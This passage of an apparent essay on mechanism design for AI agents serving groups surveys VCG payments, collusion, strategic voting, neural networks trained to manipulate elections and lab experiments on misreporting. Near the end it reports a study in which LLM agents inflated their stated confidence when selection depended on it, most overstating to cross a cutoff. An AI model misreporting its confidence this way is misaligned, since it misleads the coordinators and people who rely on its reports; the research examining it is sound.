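The agent could also attach a cost to reports directly, by charging money. Under the *Clarke rule*, each person reports what each option is worth to her in euros, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. She then pays

(others' total for the option that would win without her) − (others' total for the option that wins)

so that she bears the loss her report causes everyone else. This is the best-known form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973.

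Suppose the hiring committee has narrowed its choice to Arden and Birch. Mina values Arden at 30 euros more than Birch, and Tom values Arden at 10 euros more, while Petra values Birch at 50 euros more than Arden. If all three report honestly, Birch wins by 50 to 40. Without Petra, Arden would have won, and Mina and Tom would have been 40 euros better off in total. Petra therefore pays 40 euros, but is still 10 euros better off than if Arden had won. Mina and Tom pay nothing.

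If Mina claims that Arden is worth 100 euros more to her than Birch, Arden wins by 110 to 50. Without her report, Birch would have won by 50 to 10, so she pays the difference of 40 euros for a result worth 30 to her. Petra can't lower her payment by claiming less than 50, because that payment depends only on what the others report. If she claims less than 40, she loses Birch.

The rule works for any number of options. After the payment, a person is left with her own value for the winning option plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount she can't influence. An honest report makes the agent choose the option that maximises this total. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because the rule assumes that people can put a price on every outcome and that each person's satisfaction falls by the amount she pays.

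Unlike a fixed cost of lying, the payment grows with the stakes. If every value in the example were a thousand times larger, Mina's lie would gain her 30,000 euros but cost her 40,000. The rule also produces outcomes that the lottery and majority voting missed. In the earlier examples, the stairwell would be painted white without charging anybody, and the lift would be built for the member who values it at 100, at a charge to that member of 9.

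### Payments for training a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which is a program that scores possible answers. The company trains the language model to maximise the groups' total score, weighted by size, minus a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

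They show that without payments, a group usually gains by lying. A group that sees some value in every answer but likes some more than others can get a model it prefers by scoring its least favourite answer below its true value, whatever the other groups report. With a version of the Clarke payment that takes the penalty into account, reporting both size and scores truthfully is always best. If the company uses scores that contain small errors, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores, where ε is the largest error.

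Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation because the company needs an additional training run for each group to find out which model it would have trained without that group. For 25 members with separate preferences, that means 26 runs instead of one. The company could reduce the computation by using intermediate versions from the main run, but then the guarantee would no longer be strict. It could also stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may require the company to pay some groups.

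Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. In one task, one simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, one group mainly wanted good summaries and the other mainly wanted faithful ones. The first group either overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group. Both lies got it a model it valued more, but they also raised its payments enough that honesty left it best off in every case. The experiment shows that lying can get a group a model it prefers in a real training setup. It provides little evidence about whether people would be honest, because the groups were programs and the researchers calculated the payments for them.

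People may also find it hard to state their values in euros. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each person's costs from her choices between pairs of options. In its example, an electricity company pays households to shift their heating or laundry to other times. As with the median algorithm, asking four times as many questions halves the most a household can gain by lying. The method still assumes that these costs can be expressed in money and that the company knows how noisy people's choices are.

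Payments can also encourage truthful answers to subjective questions when nobody can check the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions one such method, peer prediction. One version rewards people for giving the same answer as someone else. This may make a bored rater more careful, but a rater who wants to steer the model may value that influence more than the reward.

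### Who can pay and who can collude

The Clarke rule favours people with more money. Petra may hardly notice 50 euros, while for Mina 30 euros may be several days' food, but the rule still counts Petra's preference as the stronger one. If the member who needs the lift can afford to offer only 8 euros, the agent builds the bicycle shed because the other nine offer 9 in total. Even if she can afford the lift, she has to pay for needing it, while her neighbours pay nothing. Fickinger and colleagues raise a similar objection to schemes in which voters pay to show how strongly they feel, because willingness to pay is a poor guide to welfare when wealth is unequal.

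Collusion can defeat the rule. Suppose Mina and Tom both claim that Arden is worth 100 euros more to them. Arden wins by 200 to 50. If either report were removed, Arden would still win by 100 to 50, so neither pays anything. They get a result worth 40 euros to them together, while Petra loses one worth 50 to her. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement, so they don't need to trust each other much. If the agent can't verify identities, Mina could do the same alone with a second account.

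The cooperative must also decide what to do with the money. If it divides Petra's 40 euros between Mina and Tom, Mina gets 20. But if Mina claims 39 instead of 30, Birch still wins, Petra pays 49, and Mina gets 24.50. To keep everyone honest, the agent has to send the money somewhere that doesn't benefit the members, or share it in a way that their reports can't affect.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical in real-world applications". That seems right for many uses of RLHF, because developers pay raters, and few raters would accept a job in which they had to pay whenever their answers changed the model.

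A newer concern is that people may leave the reporting to AI delegates. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, argues that VCG payments then fail, because a language model may report different preferences depending on its prompt and so has no single true valuation. This is a serious problem if the delegate's own preferences are supposed to count. But if it reports on Ruth's behalf, the preferences that count are hers, and they don't change with the prompt. She still does best if it reports them accurately, though she may not notice when it doesn't.

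Checking some of the claims could replace part of the payments. Ceppi (2018), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, asks how much checking an agent needs to keep people honest without charging them. For example, it might be enough that nobody can claim a higher value than the true one. Fickinger and colleagues describe their remedy as a softer version of this, in which people can still lie but lose something by doing so. The cooperative's agent could send someone to see whether a household's roof leaks, and it could confirm that a member needs a lift, but how much Petra dislikes Arden would be much harder to check.

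## The view that gaming is too rare or too small to matter

Lotteries, medians, payments and checks all have drawbacks, and a group could do without them if its members seldom had good reason to lie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows for this, because it guarantees only that there is at least one set of ballots at which someone could gain by lying. People who think misreporting hardly matters can argue that one report seldom changes the result in a large group, that nobody knows enough about the other reports to choose the right lie, and that the right lie would be hard to work out even with that knowledge.

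### One vote among thousands

Suppose a housing association with 10,001 tenants hires the firm with the most first choices. One tenant, Vera, likes Cole best, then Arden, then Birch. She expects each of the other 10,000 to vote for Arden or Birch with equal probability. Cole cannot win, so she considers voting for Arden. Her switch matters only if the others split exactly 5,000 to 5,000, and the chance of that is

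√(2 / (π · 10,000)) ≈ 0.8%

Even then, she only turns a coin toss into a win for Arden. If Arden is worth 1,000 euros more to her than Birch, the lie is worth about 4 euros on average. In *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) use an example of this kind to show that the gain falls with the square root of the number of voters, so a group 100 times as large cuts the gain to about a tenth.

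A lie has the best chance of changing the result when the other voters are expected to split evenly. Suppose there are a million other voters, and Vera is sure that each votes for Arden with probability 51%. The chance of a tie is then about 1 in 10^90. If she is unsure of the percentage and thinks every value from 49% to 53% is equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 40,000. Leung and colleagues take this contrast from a 1981 paper by Chamberlain and Rothschild.

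In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2019) turned the argument from numbers into a test for rules. They ask whether honesty is best for a person who treats the rule's "prices" as beyond her control, as a shopper treats the price of bread. A price can be any statistic that plays this role, such as the odds of getting a popular item. Their test is weaker than strategy-proofness in two ways. Once the group is large enough, honesty only has to do as well as the best report to within a small amount ε, and a person judges it by her average result over what the others might report, not by her result for each set of reports they could make.

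Some rules fail this test at any size. Suppose an agent assigns 3,000 garden plots to 3,000 tenants, with 1,000 plots by the river, 1,000 on the hill and 1,000 by the road. It gives each site first to the tenants who rank it first, and draws lots if there are too many. Two thousand tenants rank the river first and the hill second, and the other thousand rank the hill first. One of the 2,000 values the three sites at 10, 8 and 0. If she is honest, she has a 50% chance of a river plot and otherwise ends up by the road, because the hill is already full, so her expected value is 5. If she ranks the hill first, she almost certainly gets a plot there, worth 8. She would gain just as much with 3 million tenants and plots in the same proportions, because she can profit from the lie without changing the odds, as long as she knows them.

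The mean rule passes the test because the most a person can gain by lying shrinks as the group grows. But most people can still gain something by misreporting. Every report moves the result, so a tenant who wants a lower figure than the others does best by reporting 0, even in a group of 10,000. The small exaggerations can also add up, as they did among the 100 households.

Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004), in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, explain why the possible gain from lying shrinks in large groups. They studied rules that treat everyone alike, for people whose satisfaction never changes abruptly with the result. Under such a rule, the gain becomes negligible in large groups if and only if each person's influence shrinks to zero. With at least five people, the mean rule is the only unanimous rule of this kind that needs the fewest possible people to keep the gain within a given limit.

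The repairs budget shows why the mean does well by this standard. If all 25 members change their reports from 0 to 100, one after another, a unanimous rule has to move the result by 100 points, so at least one change must move it by 4 points or more. Under the mean rule, each change moves it by exactly 4. Under the median rule, the thirteenth change moves it by 100 points and the others don't move it at all. Yet the median rule gives people with single-peaked preferences no reason to lie, while the mean rule can give them one. Small influence usefully limits what a liar can gain, but it does not guarantee that honesty is a person's best choice.

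### Households, teams and blocs

Many agents will serve groups far smaller than Vera's. In a cooperative of 25, a member in her position would find the other 24 evenly split 16% of the time. On a committee of three, the other two would split half the time. An agent that plans a family's holidays or a team's work serves too few people for group size to protect it from gaming.

Members of a large group can also act together in small blocs. Suppose 101 tenants share Vera's ranking and agree to vote for Arden, while the other 9,900 still choose between Arden and Birch at random. The bloc is only 1% of the voters, but it turns a defeat for Arden into a victory about 34% of the time. Under the mean rule, a bloc's influence is the sum of its members' shares. Ruth could lower the cooperative's budget result by 1.6 points by reporting 0 instead of 40. If four neighbours who also want 40 join her,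 they lower it by 8 points, as long as the others want enough to keep the result above 40. Renault and Trannoy note that a voter in their model can stand for a whole household, constituency or country, with a weight equal to its share of the population.

The relevant number is therefore how many independent decisions people make about what to report. When a tenants' association or a trade union tells its members how to answer, thousands of reports can reflect only a few independent decisions.

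### Not knowing the other reports

Ruth gains by switching from Cole to Birch only if Birch is close enough to Arden for her vote to count. A member who knows nothing about her neighbours can't tell whether to switch, or to which firm. Leung and colleagues cite a result by Majumdar and Sen that a voter who believes every ranking is equally likely for everybody else has no reason to lie under a large class of voting rules. If the agent counts first choices, for example, she would consider any two firms equally likely to be tied for the lead, so she does best by voting for the one she likes most.

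This requires Ruth to know very little about the other voters. She would have to believe that Cole is as popular as Arden, and one conversation could change her mind. Majumdar and Sen also found that no reasonable rule that doesn't use chance keeps voters honest under every belief in a large set, even if voters treat the others' rankings as independent of one another.

McLennan's theorem, described earlier, leaves only random dictatorship, even though it allows chance and assumes that a voter treats the other ballots as independent draws from one distribution. It requires that the rule never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one. Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, showed that rules that break this requirement very rarely are still close to random dictatorship. In place of McLennan's requirement, they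 assumed only that for each option there is at least one set of ballots, all with that option on top, for which the rule picks it with probability at least 1 − ε. If the rule also treats voters alike, has at least three options and rewards honesty under all such beliefs, then its probabilities differ from those of random dictatorship by at most a fixed multiple of ε.

The difficult part of the proof was showing that the multiple doesn't grow with the number of voters, n. A simple extension of McLennan's argument would have given a limit proportional to εn, so a rule that ignored a consensus one time in n could have been very different from a lottery.

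The positive result in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* depends on a further restriction. Leung and colleagues assume that people think in rough categories, so that a voter's probabilities are always multiples of some fixed step, such as 10%. They then change the usual count of first choices:

1. If one option leads all the others by a wide margin, it wins.
2. Otherwise, the agent eliminates every option that trails the leader by more than the margin and recounts the ballots among the rest.
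3. It repeats this until an option wins or there is nothing left to eliminate. In the second case, the option with the most first choices wins.

The margin has to be somewhat larger than √n, because two equally popular options typically differ by about that much. With 10,001 voters, it could be 500 votes. If Vera thinks Arden and Birch are equally popular, she can be almost certain that both will stay within the margin and that Cole will drop out. Her honest ballot then counts for Arden, so she doesn't need to lie. If she thinks two firms differ in popularity, the smallest difference she can imagine is 10 percentage points, or about 1,000 votes, so she can be almost certain that the weaker one will drop out whatever she does. If she thought in steps of one percentage point, the difference could be as small as 100 votes, and the group would have to be much larger.

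Lying can still bring an exponentially small gain. Leung and colleagues remove it by occasionally running a second rule that makes every liar worse off. They assume that people also judge the options themselves in rough steps. With more than 10,000 voters, they estimate a chance of around 2^-100 that the rule chooses an option everyone thinks is worse than another. Because their rules resemble those in many real elections, they suggest that the result may help explain why there is little strategic voting in those elections.

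The cooperative is too small for this guarantee to apply, but the rule does help Ruth. Suppose the margin is 5 votes, Cole's four supporters all rank Birch second, and one of Dunn's two supporters ranks Arden second and the other Birch. With honest ballots, Cole trails Arden by 6 votes and drops out along with Dunn. Birch then beats Arden by 14 votes to 11, so Ruth gets Birch without lying.

Now suppose one of Arden's ten supporters puts Cole first. Arden and Birch have 9 votes each and Cole has 5, so only Dunn drops out. In the recount, Arden and Birch have 10 each and Cole still has 5. Nobody is outside the margin, so Arden and Birch tie. The lie turns a certain defeat for Arden into a coin toss. The liar has to know the tallies almost exactly, but she will know them if the agent displays them during the vote.

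Under some rules, not knowing other people's preferences doesn't prevent gaming, even in a large group. Lena's best report in the score lottery didn't depend on the others, and under the mean rule a member often needs to know only whether the result will be above or below her ideal. Renault and Trannoy report that in a large population, strategic voting leads to the same average whether or not people know each other's preferences.

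### Lies that are hard to find

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed another defence, which is that voters may as well be honest if they can't work out which false ballot would help them. They showed that for some voting rules, finding that ballot is computationally hard even for a voter who knows every other ballot. As the number of options grows, no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time.

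With four firms, though, a member has only 23 possible false ballots, and a computer can test them all quickly. With 20 firms there are about 2.4 × 10^18 ballots, but many voting rules have shortcuts. Under the Borda count, a single liar's best way to make a particular firm win is to rank it first and then order the others from weakest to strongest, however many firms there are.

Hardness is also a worst-case measure, so a problem can count as hard because of a few contrived cases, even if a computer solves all the others easily. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) describes a series of studies that found manipulation easy on average for various classes of rules. Similarly, in the grid example described earlier, a computer could quickly find the best misleading demonstration.

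### How often a lie would work

The strongest results on typical cases are quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They concern the share of ballot sets, all assumed equally likely, in which some voter could gain by lying. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan conjectured that this share could not be exponentially small unless the voting rule was close to one that nobody can manipulate. They measured closeness by ε, the smallest share of ballot sets for which the winner would have to change to make the rule unmanipulable.

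The difference between exponential and slower decline matters for design. If each extra voter halved the share, a group of 100 would practically never meet a chance to manipulate, and a designer could ignore the problem. With Keller, they proved the conjecture for three options, where the share is at least

C · ε⁶ / n

for some constant C. This lower limit only halves when the number of voters doubles. *The Geometry of Manipulation* extended the result to four or more options for neutral rules, which treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz removed that condition, which excludes any rule that breaks ties alphabetically or bars an ineligible candidate. With n voters and k options, they found that the share is at least

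ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · k¹⁶⁶)

For the cooperative, this is less than 1 in 10^232. Since there are only about 3 × 10^34 sets of ballots, the formula guarantees less than one, so the original theorem is stronger. The limit in *The Geometry of Manipulation* is better, but for a neutral rule in the cooperative it still guarantees fewer than 200 million sets, or about one in 10^26. Mossel and Rácz warn that their limits are not tight and that they didn't try to improve them, so the true shares may be vastly larger.

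These theorems show that no clever rule can make opportunities for manipulation vanish exponentially fast as the group grows, and that finding them isn't always hard. They don't show that manipulation is common in any particular group. In *The Geometry of Manipulation* and in Mossel and Rácz's paper, even picking a random voter and shuffling four neighbouring options on her ballot produces a successful manipulation with a probability that isn't exponentially small. On a ballot with four firms, that means shuffling the whole ranking. Someone who views misreporting as rare can fairly reply that real preferences aren't random. If 80% of members want the same firm, no single ballot matters under most rules. A program that tests lies one by one also needs to know the other ballots, as Leung and colleagues point out, so a lack of that information might still prevent manipulation where computational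 difficulty alone does not.

### Software that learns to lie

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested both defences together. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to cast one voter's ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network saw the voter's utilities and one kind of partial information, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first, or which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. It then chose a ranking to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst outcomes.

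With two of the three methods used to generate preferences, large enough networks learned to gain by manipulating all eight voting rules when they knew only the pairwise majorities. The size of the gain varied greatly. The Borda count was easy to manipulate, even for small networks. Instant runoff was quite resistant when information was limited, although a voter with full information could gain by manipulating it. Another of the eight, Nanson's rule, repeatedly eliminates the candidates with below-average Borda scores. The networks learned to gain by manipulating it too, even though other researchers had proved this computationally hard as the number of candidates grows.

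Other results support the view that voters rarely gain by misreporting. In the third set of elections, voters and candidates had positions on a plane, and voters preferred candidates close to them. Even the best networks couldn't gain by misreporting under Nanson's rule or two others, Minimax and Split Cycle. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest, while Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the networks also achieved a smaller share of the gain available to a fully informed voter. With six candidates, first-choice totals helped the networks little except under the rule that counts only first choices. An agent that uses another rule and publishes information during a vote would therefore help manipulators less by showing these totals than by showing the pairwise majorities.

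Holliday and colleagues remark that people may use a neural network to help them manipulate an election. This weakens the argument from difficulty more than the one from ignorance. The networks were trained for an average of 600 rounds of 512 elections, or about 300,000 elections each, which is more than any member of a cooperative will ever see. A user doesn't have to understand why the false ballot works, but she still has to supply the partial information. Each network was also built for one voting rule and a fixed number of voters and candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant asked to draft a report would find the same lies, or suggest them. Each was the only strategic voter in its elections, and Holliday and colleagues leave open what would happen if everyone used one.

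### Where the view fits

This view is most plausible when an agent serves thousands of people who don't coordinate, chooses from a short list by a rule under which one ballot rarely changes the result, and keeps the reports private until it acts. One example is a website that lets its verified users vote on a new default setting. No user would gain much by studying how the others might vote, and using a lottery to prevent gaming would sometimes impose an unpopular setting for little benefit. Such an agent could reasonably use a rule like Minimax.

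This view fits a household, a hiring committee or a project team badly, because one report often decides the result and people know each other's tastes. Repeated decisions make the fit worse, since last month's result shows what the others probably want. The view partly fits the cooperative. A member voting on contractors has some chances to gain by lying, but she needs good information to use them, and the agent can withhold some of it.

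When a large group sets a number by averaging, each member's gain from lying may be too small to justify the trouble, but an AI assistant that fills in the form can remove most of that trouble. If people on one side of the question exaggerate and the rest don't, a group of 10,000 ends up as far from its honest average as a group of 100. For an agent acting on the group's answers, using the median is safer than relying on the group's size to protect the average.

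## What people and language models do when reports count

Experiments can show whether people misreport their preferences when a rule lets them gain by it. In the usual design, researchers put people in small groups, assign each person an ideal result, and pay her more the closer the group's result comes to it. The researchers then know what each person wants, which an AI agent never does, and can compare it with what she reports.

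### Five people and three projects

Puppe and Rollmann brought 120 people, mostly students, into a laboratory in Karlsruhe in 2015. In groups of five, they divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean rule, and half used the median for each project, with the medians scaled to total 100. A participant earned 2 euros in a round if the result matched her ideal division, but 64 cents if five units went to the wrong project. Participants always knew their own ideal, and in some rounds they also knew everyone else's.

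Under the mean rule, only 5.7% of reports were honest, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. When people knew only their own ideal, the share of honest reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of all reports matched the equilibrium exactly, which usually meant asking for all the money to go to one project, and almost half came close. People exaggerate under the mean rule when it is easy to see how, and Puppe and Rollmann see the same pattern in an earlier experiment on a single scale, *Strategy versus Sincerity in Mean Voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011).

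People misreport less well when the best lie is harder to find. Suppose three households ask for everything to go to the roof and one asks for everything to go to the garden. The fifth wants 30 for the stairs, 15 for the garden and 55 for the roof. If she exaggerates by asking for everything to go to the roof, the result is 0 for the stairs, 20 for the garden and 80 for the roof. She does much better to ask for everything to go to the stairs, although she wants less for them than for the roof, because the result is then 20, 20 and 60. In the set of ideals that included hers, only 11% of reports matched the equilibrium. Many people were still acting strategically, though, since 28% of reports were the best response to the result of the previous round.

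Lying can also be profitable under the scaled medians, as in the earlier example of the stairs, the garden and the roof. That example comes from this experiment, and no participant in Household 1's position found the profitable lie.

People earned an average of 39 cents a round under the median rules and 33 cents under the mean rule. The gap was wider when they knew each other's ideals, with averages of 43 and 34 cents. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen the ideals so that the main equilibrium gave the same result under the median and mean rules, so the difference comes from how people behaved and how their mistakes affected the result under each rule. Every misjudged report changes the result under the mean rule, but many have no effect under the median rules. Puppe and Rollmann caution that the comparison depends on the four sets of ideals they used.

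### Learning to exaggerate

In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) ran a simpler experiment in Milan with 168 students in groups of 21. Each student was given an ideal number between 0 and 20 and chose a number on the same scale. The result was the average of the 21 choices. In half the groups, students knew how the others' ideals were distributed. In those groups, 44% of choices were full exaggerations, meaning 0 from someone with an ideal below 10 or 20 from someone with an ideal above it, and 9% were honest. The rest were neither, and a few students chose the wrong end of the scale. The figures were similar in the groups that didn't know the distribution.

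In the first five rounds, nobody saw the results, and only about a quarter of choices were full exaggerations. People then kept the same ideal for five rounds and saw the result of each. In the groups that didn't know the distribution, full exaggerations rose from 30% in the first two of these rounds to 51% in the last two. When people received a new ideal, the share fell to 39%, then rose to 60%. What they had learned was partly specific to the old ideal, so they had to relearn some of it for the new one. Members of a cooperative usually want much the same thing from year to year, so they would have to relearn less often.

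People exaggerated even though they had little to gain. One person among 21 can move the average by less than a point, which is worth under 5% of the most that a round could pay. The pattern across the scale doesn't fit either of the earlier views of stakes very well. On the threshold view, everyone whose ideal differs from the expected result should exaggerate fully. On the cost view, people with more to gain should exaggerate fully more often. People near the middle have more to gain, since someone with an ideal of 12 can raise the average by 8/21 of a point by choosing 20, while someone with an ideal of 18 can raise it by only 2/21. Yet people near the middle exaggerated fully 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those near the ends.

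Part of this difference may come from the measure, since someone who wants 18 and chooses 20 is barely exaggerating. People near the middle may also have been less sure whether the result would fall above or below their ideal.

### Throwing out the extremes

*Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) shows that ignoring the highest and lowest reports and averaging the rest doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, unless only the median is left. Some sports use this *trimmed mean* for judges' scores, and important financial benchmarks discard the highest quarter and lowest quarter of reports.

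The five households that wanted 10, 20, 50, 60 and 70 illustrate why. If all are honest, the agent drops 10 and 70 and averages the others, which gives 43.3. The household that wants 70 can't raise this by reporting 100, because the agent drops its report anyway, but the household that wants 60 can. If it reports 100, the agent drops that report and keeps the 70, and the result rises to 46.7. The household that wants 70 can then raise the result to 56.7 by reporting 100 too, because its report now counts. The households that want 10 and 20 can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the result to 50. Four of the five households are then reporting an extreme, as they were under the plain mean.

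Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students in Cyprus. Groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100 by taking the mean, trimmed mean or median of their votes, for up to 80 rounds. Everyone knew everyone else's ideal and could watch the others' votes change until time ran out, so they had more information than a running total would give the cooperative. The table shows how far people's votes were from their ideals on average, by where those ideals ranked in their group.

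| Rule | Middle person | Second and fourth | Two outermost | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.0 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 20.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 14.3 | 23.6 | 16.8 | 19.5 |
| Median | 2.8 | 10.4 | 18.6 | 12.5 |

Trimming the extremes made hardly any difference overall. The group's result was 8.5 points from the honest result under the mean and 9.4 under the trimmed mean. Under the median, it was only 2.3 points off, which could be due to chance. The researchers picked sets of ideals that would bring out differences between the rules, so these distances probably aren't typical of ordinary groups.

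### Misreporting when honesty is best

The last row of the table shows that the two outermost people strayed as far from their ideals under the median rule as under the mean, which is surprising because nobody can gain by misreporting under the median. When De Sinopoli and colleagues also ran their experiment with the median, using 84 more students, only 20% of choices were honest, and this share didn't grow with experience. The share in Karlsruhe was 19%.

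One reason is that a lie often does the liar no harm, because most reports can change a good deal without moving the median. In Karlsruhe, when people knew each other's ideals, 24% of the reports under the medians were honest and 44% were false but harmless to the person who made them, assuming the others were honest. People also seemed to notice when their report mattered. Those who held the middle position on every project, or could get their ideal by a clever lie, were honest 42% of the time, while everybody else was honest 19% of the time.

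The remaining third or so of reports were false and gave the person a worse result than she could have had, again assuming the others were honest. Some of these were probably plain mistakes. Others may come from treating the median like an average. In Milan, many people chose a number on their own side of the previous result, as if to pull the next one towards them. In the Karlsruhe questionnaire, some participants said they had "tried to irritate the others".

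Experiments on matching, where people rank schools, jobs or other places and a rule assigns them, show that this doesn't happen only with medians. Suppose the cooperative's members rank the parking spaces, and the agent uses a form of random serial dictatorship, going through the members in random order and giving each the remaining space she ranked highest. Ranking honestly is always best, and a false ranking can leave a member with a space she likes less. Yet *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites one experiment in which 60% of people ranked honestly under this rule and another in which only 40% did.

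In one experiment, people were more honest under a rule that sometimes rewards lying than under one that never does. The rule that never does was *deferred acceptance*, in which applicants apply to places in order of preference, and each place provisionally keeps its best applicant until a better one applies. The other was a modified version that gives applicants better places overall by setting aside claims that block others without helping the person who holds them. Between 65 and 70% of people were honest under the modified version, compared with 45 to 55% under the original. A proof that honesty is best evidently does little to make people honest if they don't understand or believe it. An agent could explain the rule to each member and answer her questions, but none of the three budget experiments tested whether that helps.

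Random dictatorship over contractors is easier to understand than any of these rules, because a member only has to name the firm she wants most. I expect members to report more honestly than in the parking example, but the experiments above don't test this.

If most false reports don't change the median, the agent can still make a good decision from the reports, but it can't treat them as a record of what people want. A cooperative that set its budget at the median of its members' figures and then published those figures as a survey of opinion could badly misjudge how divided the members were.

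### Lies for money

In all three budget experiments, researchers assigned the ideals and asked people to choose a number or divide a sum. The instructions in Milan didn't mention voting. Someone whose assigned ideal was 14 could choose 20 without saying anything false about herself. These experiments therefore show how well people spot an advantage, but not whether they would lie to get it. Some participants may still have felt uneasy, since women exaggerated less than men in Milan, and De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a greater reluctance to lie.

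Other researchers study lying itself. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private and gets more money the higher the number she reports. No one can prove that she lied, but researchers can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the reward made little difference.

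Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and Cheating*, found a reason why higher rewards had seemed not to increase lying. They first replicated the earlier finding, then removed any chance of exposure by asking participants to report something that existed only in their heads. People now lied more when the reward was higher, apparently because fear of exposure no longer held them back.

Preferences also exist only in a person's head, so nobody can look up how much Ruth likes Cole. That makes her situation more like the second experiment than the first, and I expect higher stakes would tempt her to misreport. But her neighbours, unlike a stranger in a laboratory, may know her well enough to be suspicious.

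A tactical vote also differs enough from a private lie that the figures are hard to carry over. Someone who lies about a die takes money from a researcher and knows exactly how much she will get. Ruth takes something from her neighbours, may get nothing in return, and can tell herself that voting for Birch is an ordinary way to use a ballot. Many people who would never lie about a die probably see nothing dishonest in such a vote. Others may think it worse to mislead their neighbours than to take a few euros from a university.

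None of the three budget experiments varied how much a point was worth, so they can't show whether people exaggerate more under the mean rule as the stakes rise. That is the prediction that matters most for an agent.

### Honest messages in a committee

Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, found much more honesty. They put 186 people in Berlin into committees of three, which had to guess whether an urn was red or blue. Each person saw a ball that had a 60% chance of matching the urn's colour, sent the others a message about it, and then voted. Each member earned 40 cents if the committee was right, and anyone who voted red earned an extra 10 cents whatever the outcome. In other sessions, these amounts were 35 and 15 cents.

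Most people reported the colour they had seen, even though the bonus gave each of them a reason to vote red and hope that the other two would vote for the right colour. Those who had seen a blue ball reported red only 13 to 16% of the time, and those who had seen red reported it 79 to 96% of the time. Standard theory predicted less reliable messages. Under majority voting with the smaller bonus, people who had seen blue should have reported red 56% of the time, and with the larger bonus the messages should have conveyed no information. Committees were also more likely than the theory predicted to choose the colour that most of their members had seen.

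The result is less encouraging for the cooperative than it looks, because people had little to gain by lying. Given how the others behaved, lying would have raised earnings only for people who had seen blue in the sessions with the larger bonus, by one or two cents a round on average. In all other cases, telling the truth earned at least as much. People were also reporting a fact about a ball, not a preference, and they all earned more if the committee was right. Members who disagree about what they want don't share a goal in this way.

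Breitmoser and Valasek attribute the honesty mainly to people putting too much faith in the latest piece of information, rather than to a dislike of lying. People overrated the ball they had seen, so they thought telling the others about it mattered more than it did. If that is right, people told the truth partly because they thought it would help, and they might behave differently where a lie looks more useful.

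### When confidence decides who is selected

No published experiment seems to have had the same people report the same preferences first to a system that only describes them and then to one that acts on them. The ticket-stub experiment came close, but it used different people in each group and a rule under which honesty was best. The nearest direct comparison is of language models that reported on their own work, not on anyone's preferences.

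Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, gave 200 web-search tasks to groups of six agents running on three models. Each agent found a candidate answer and stated how confident it was, from 0 to 1, that the answer was relevant. The researchers then fixed the answer and the evidence and asked the same model for its confidence again. In one condition nothing depended on the reply, while in another a coordinator would select the two agents with the highest confidence, and the prompt described a payoff for being selected.

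Stated confidence was 0.218 higher when selection depended on it. Of the agents that could pass the selection cutoff by overstating their confidence, 96% did so. The models' figures also differed by 0.185 on average when nothing depended on them, but the comparison between the two conditions accounts for this.

Zhou and colleagues then added a *proper scoring rule*, which pays most, on average, for an honest estimate. This reduced the inflation to 0.070, but 52% still crossed the cutoff. The reason is that a small overstatement costs very little under such a rule, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit of selection at once. If d is the overstatement, b the benefit and η the weight of the score, the overstatement pays when

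b > η · d²

When η is 1, an agent that is 60% confident but must report 70% to be selected loses only 0.1² = 0.01 from its expected score by overstating. If being selected is worth more than that to the agent, it gains by overstating. A scoring rule therefore fails to deter misreporting when the stakes are high enough, just as a fixed penalty for lying does.

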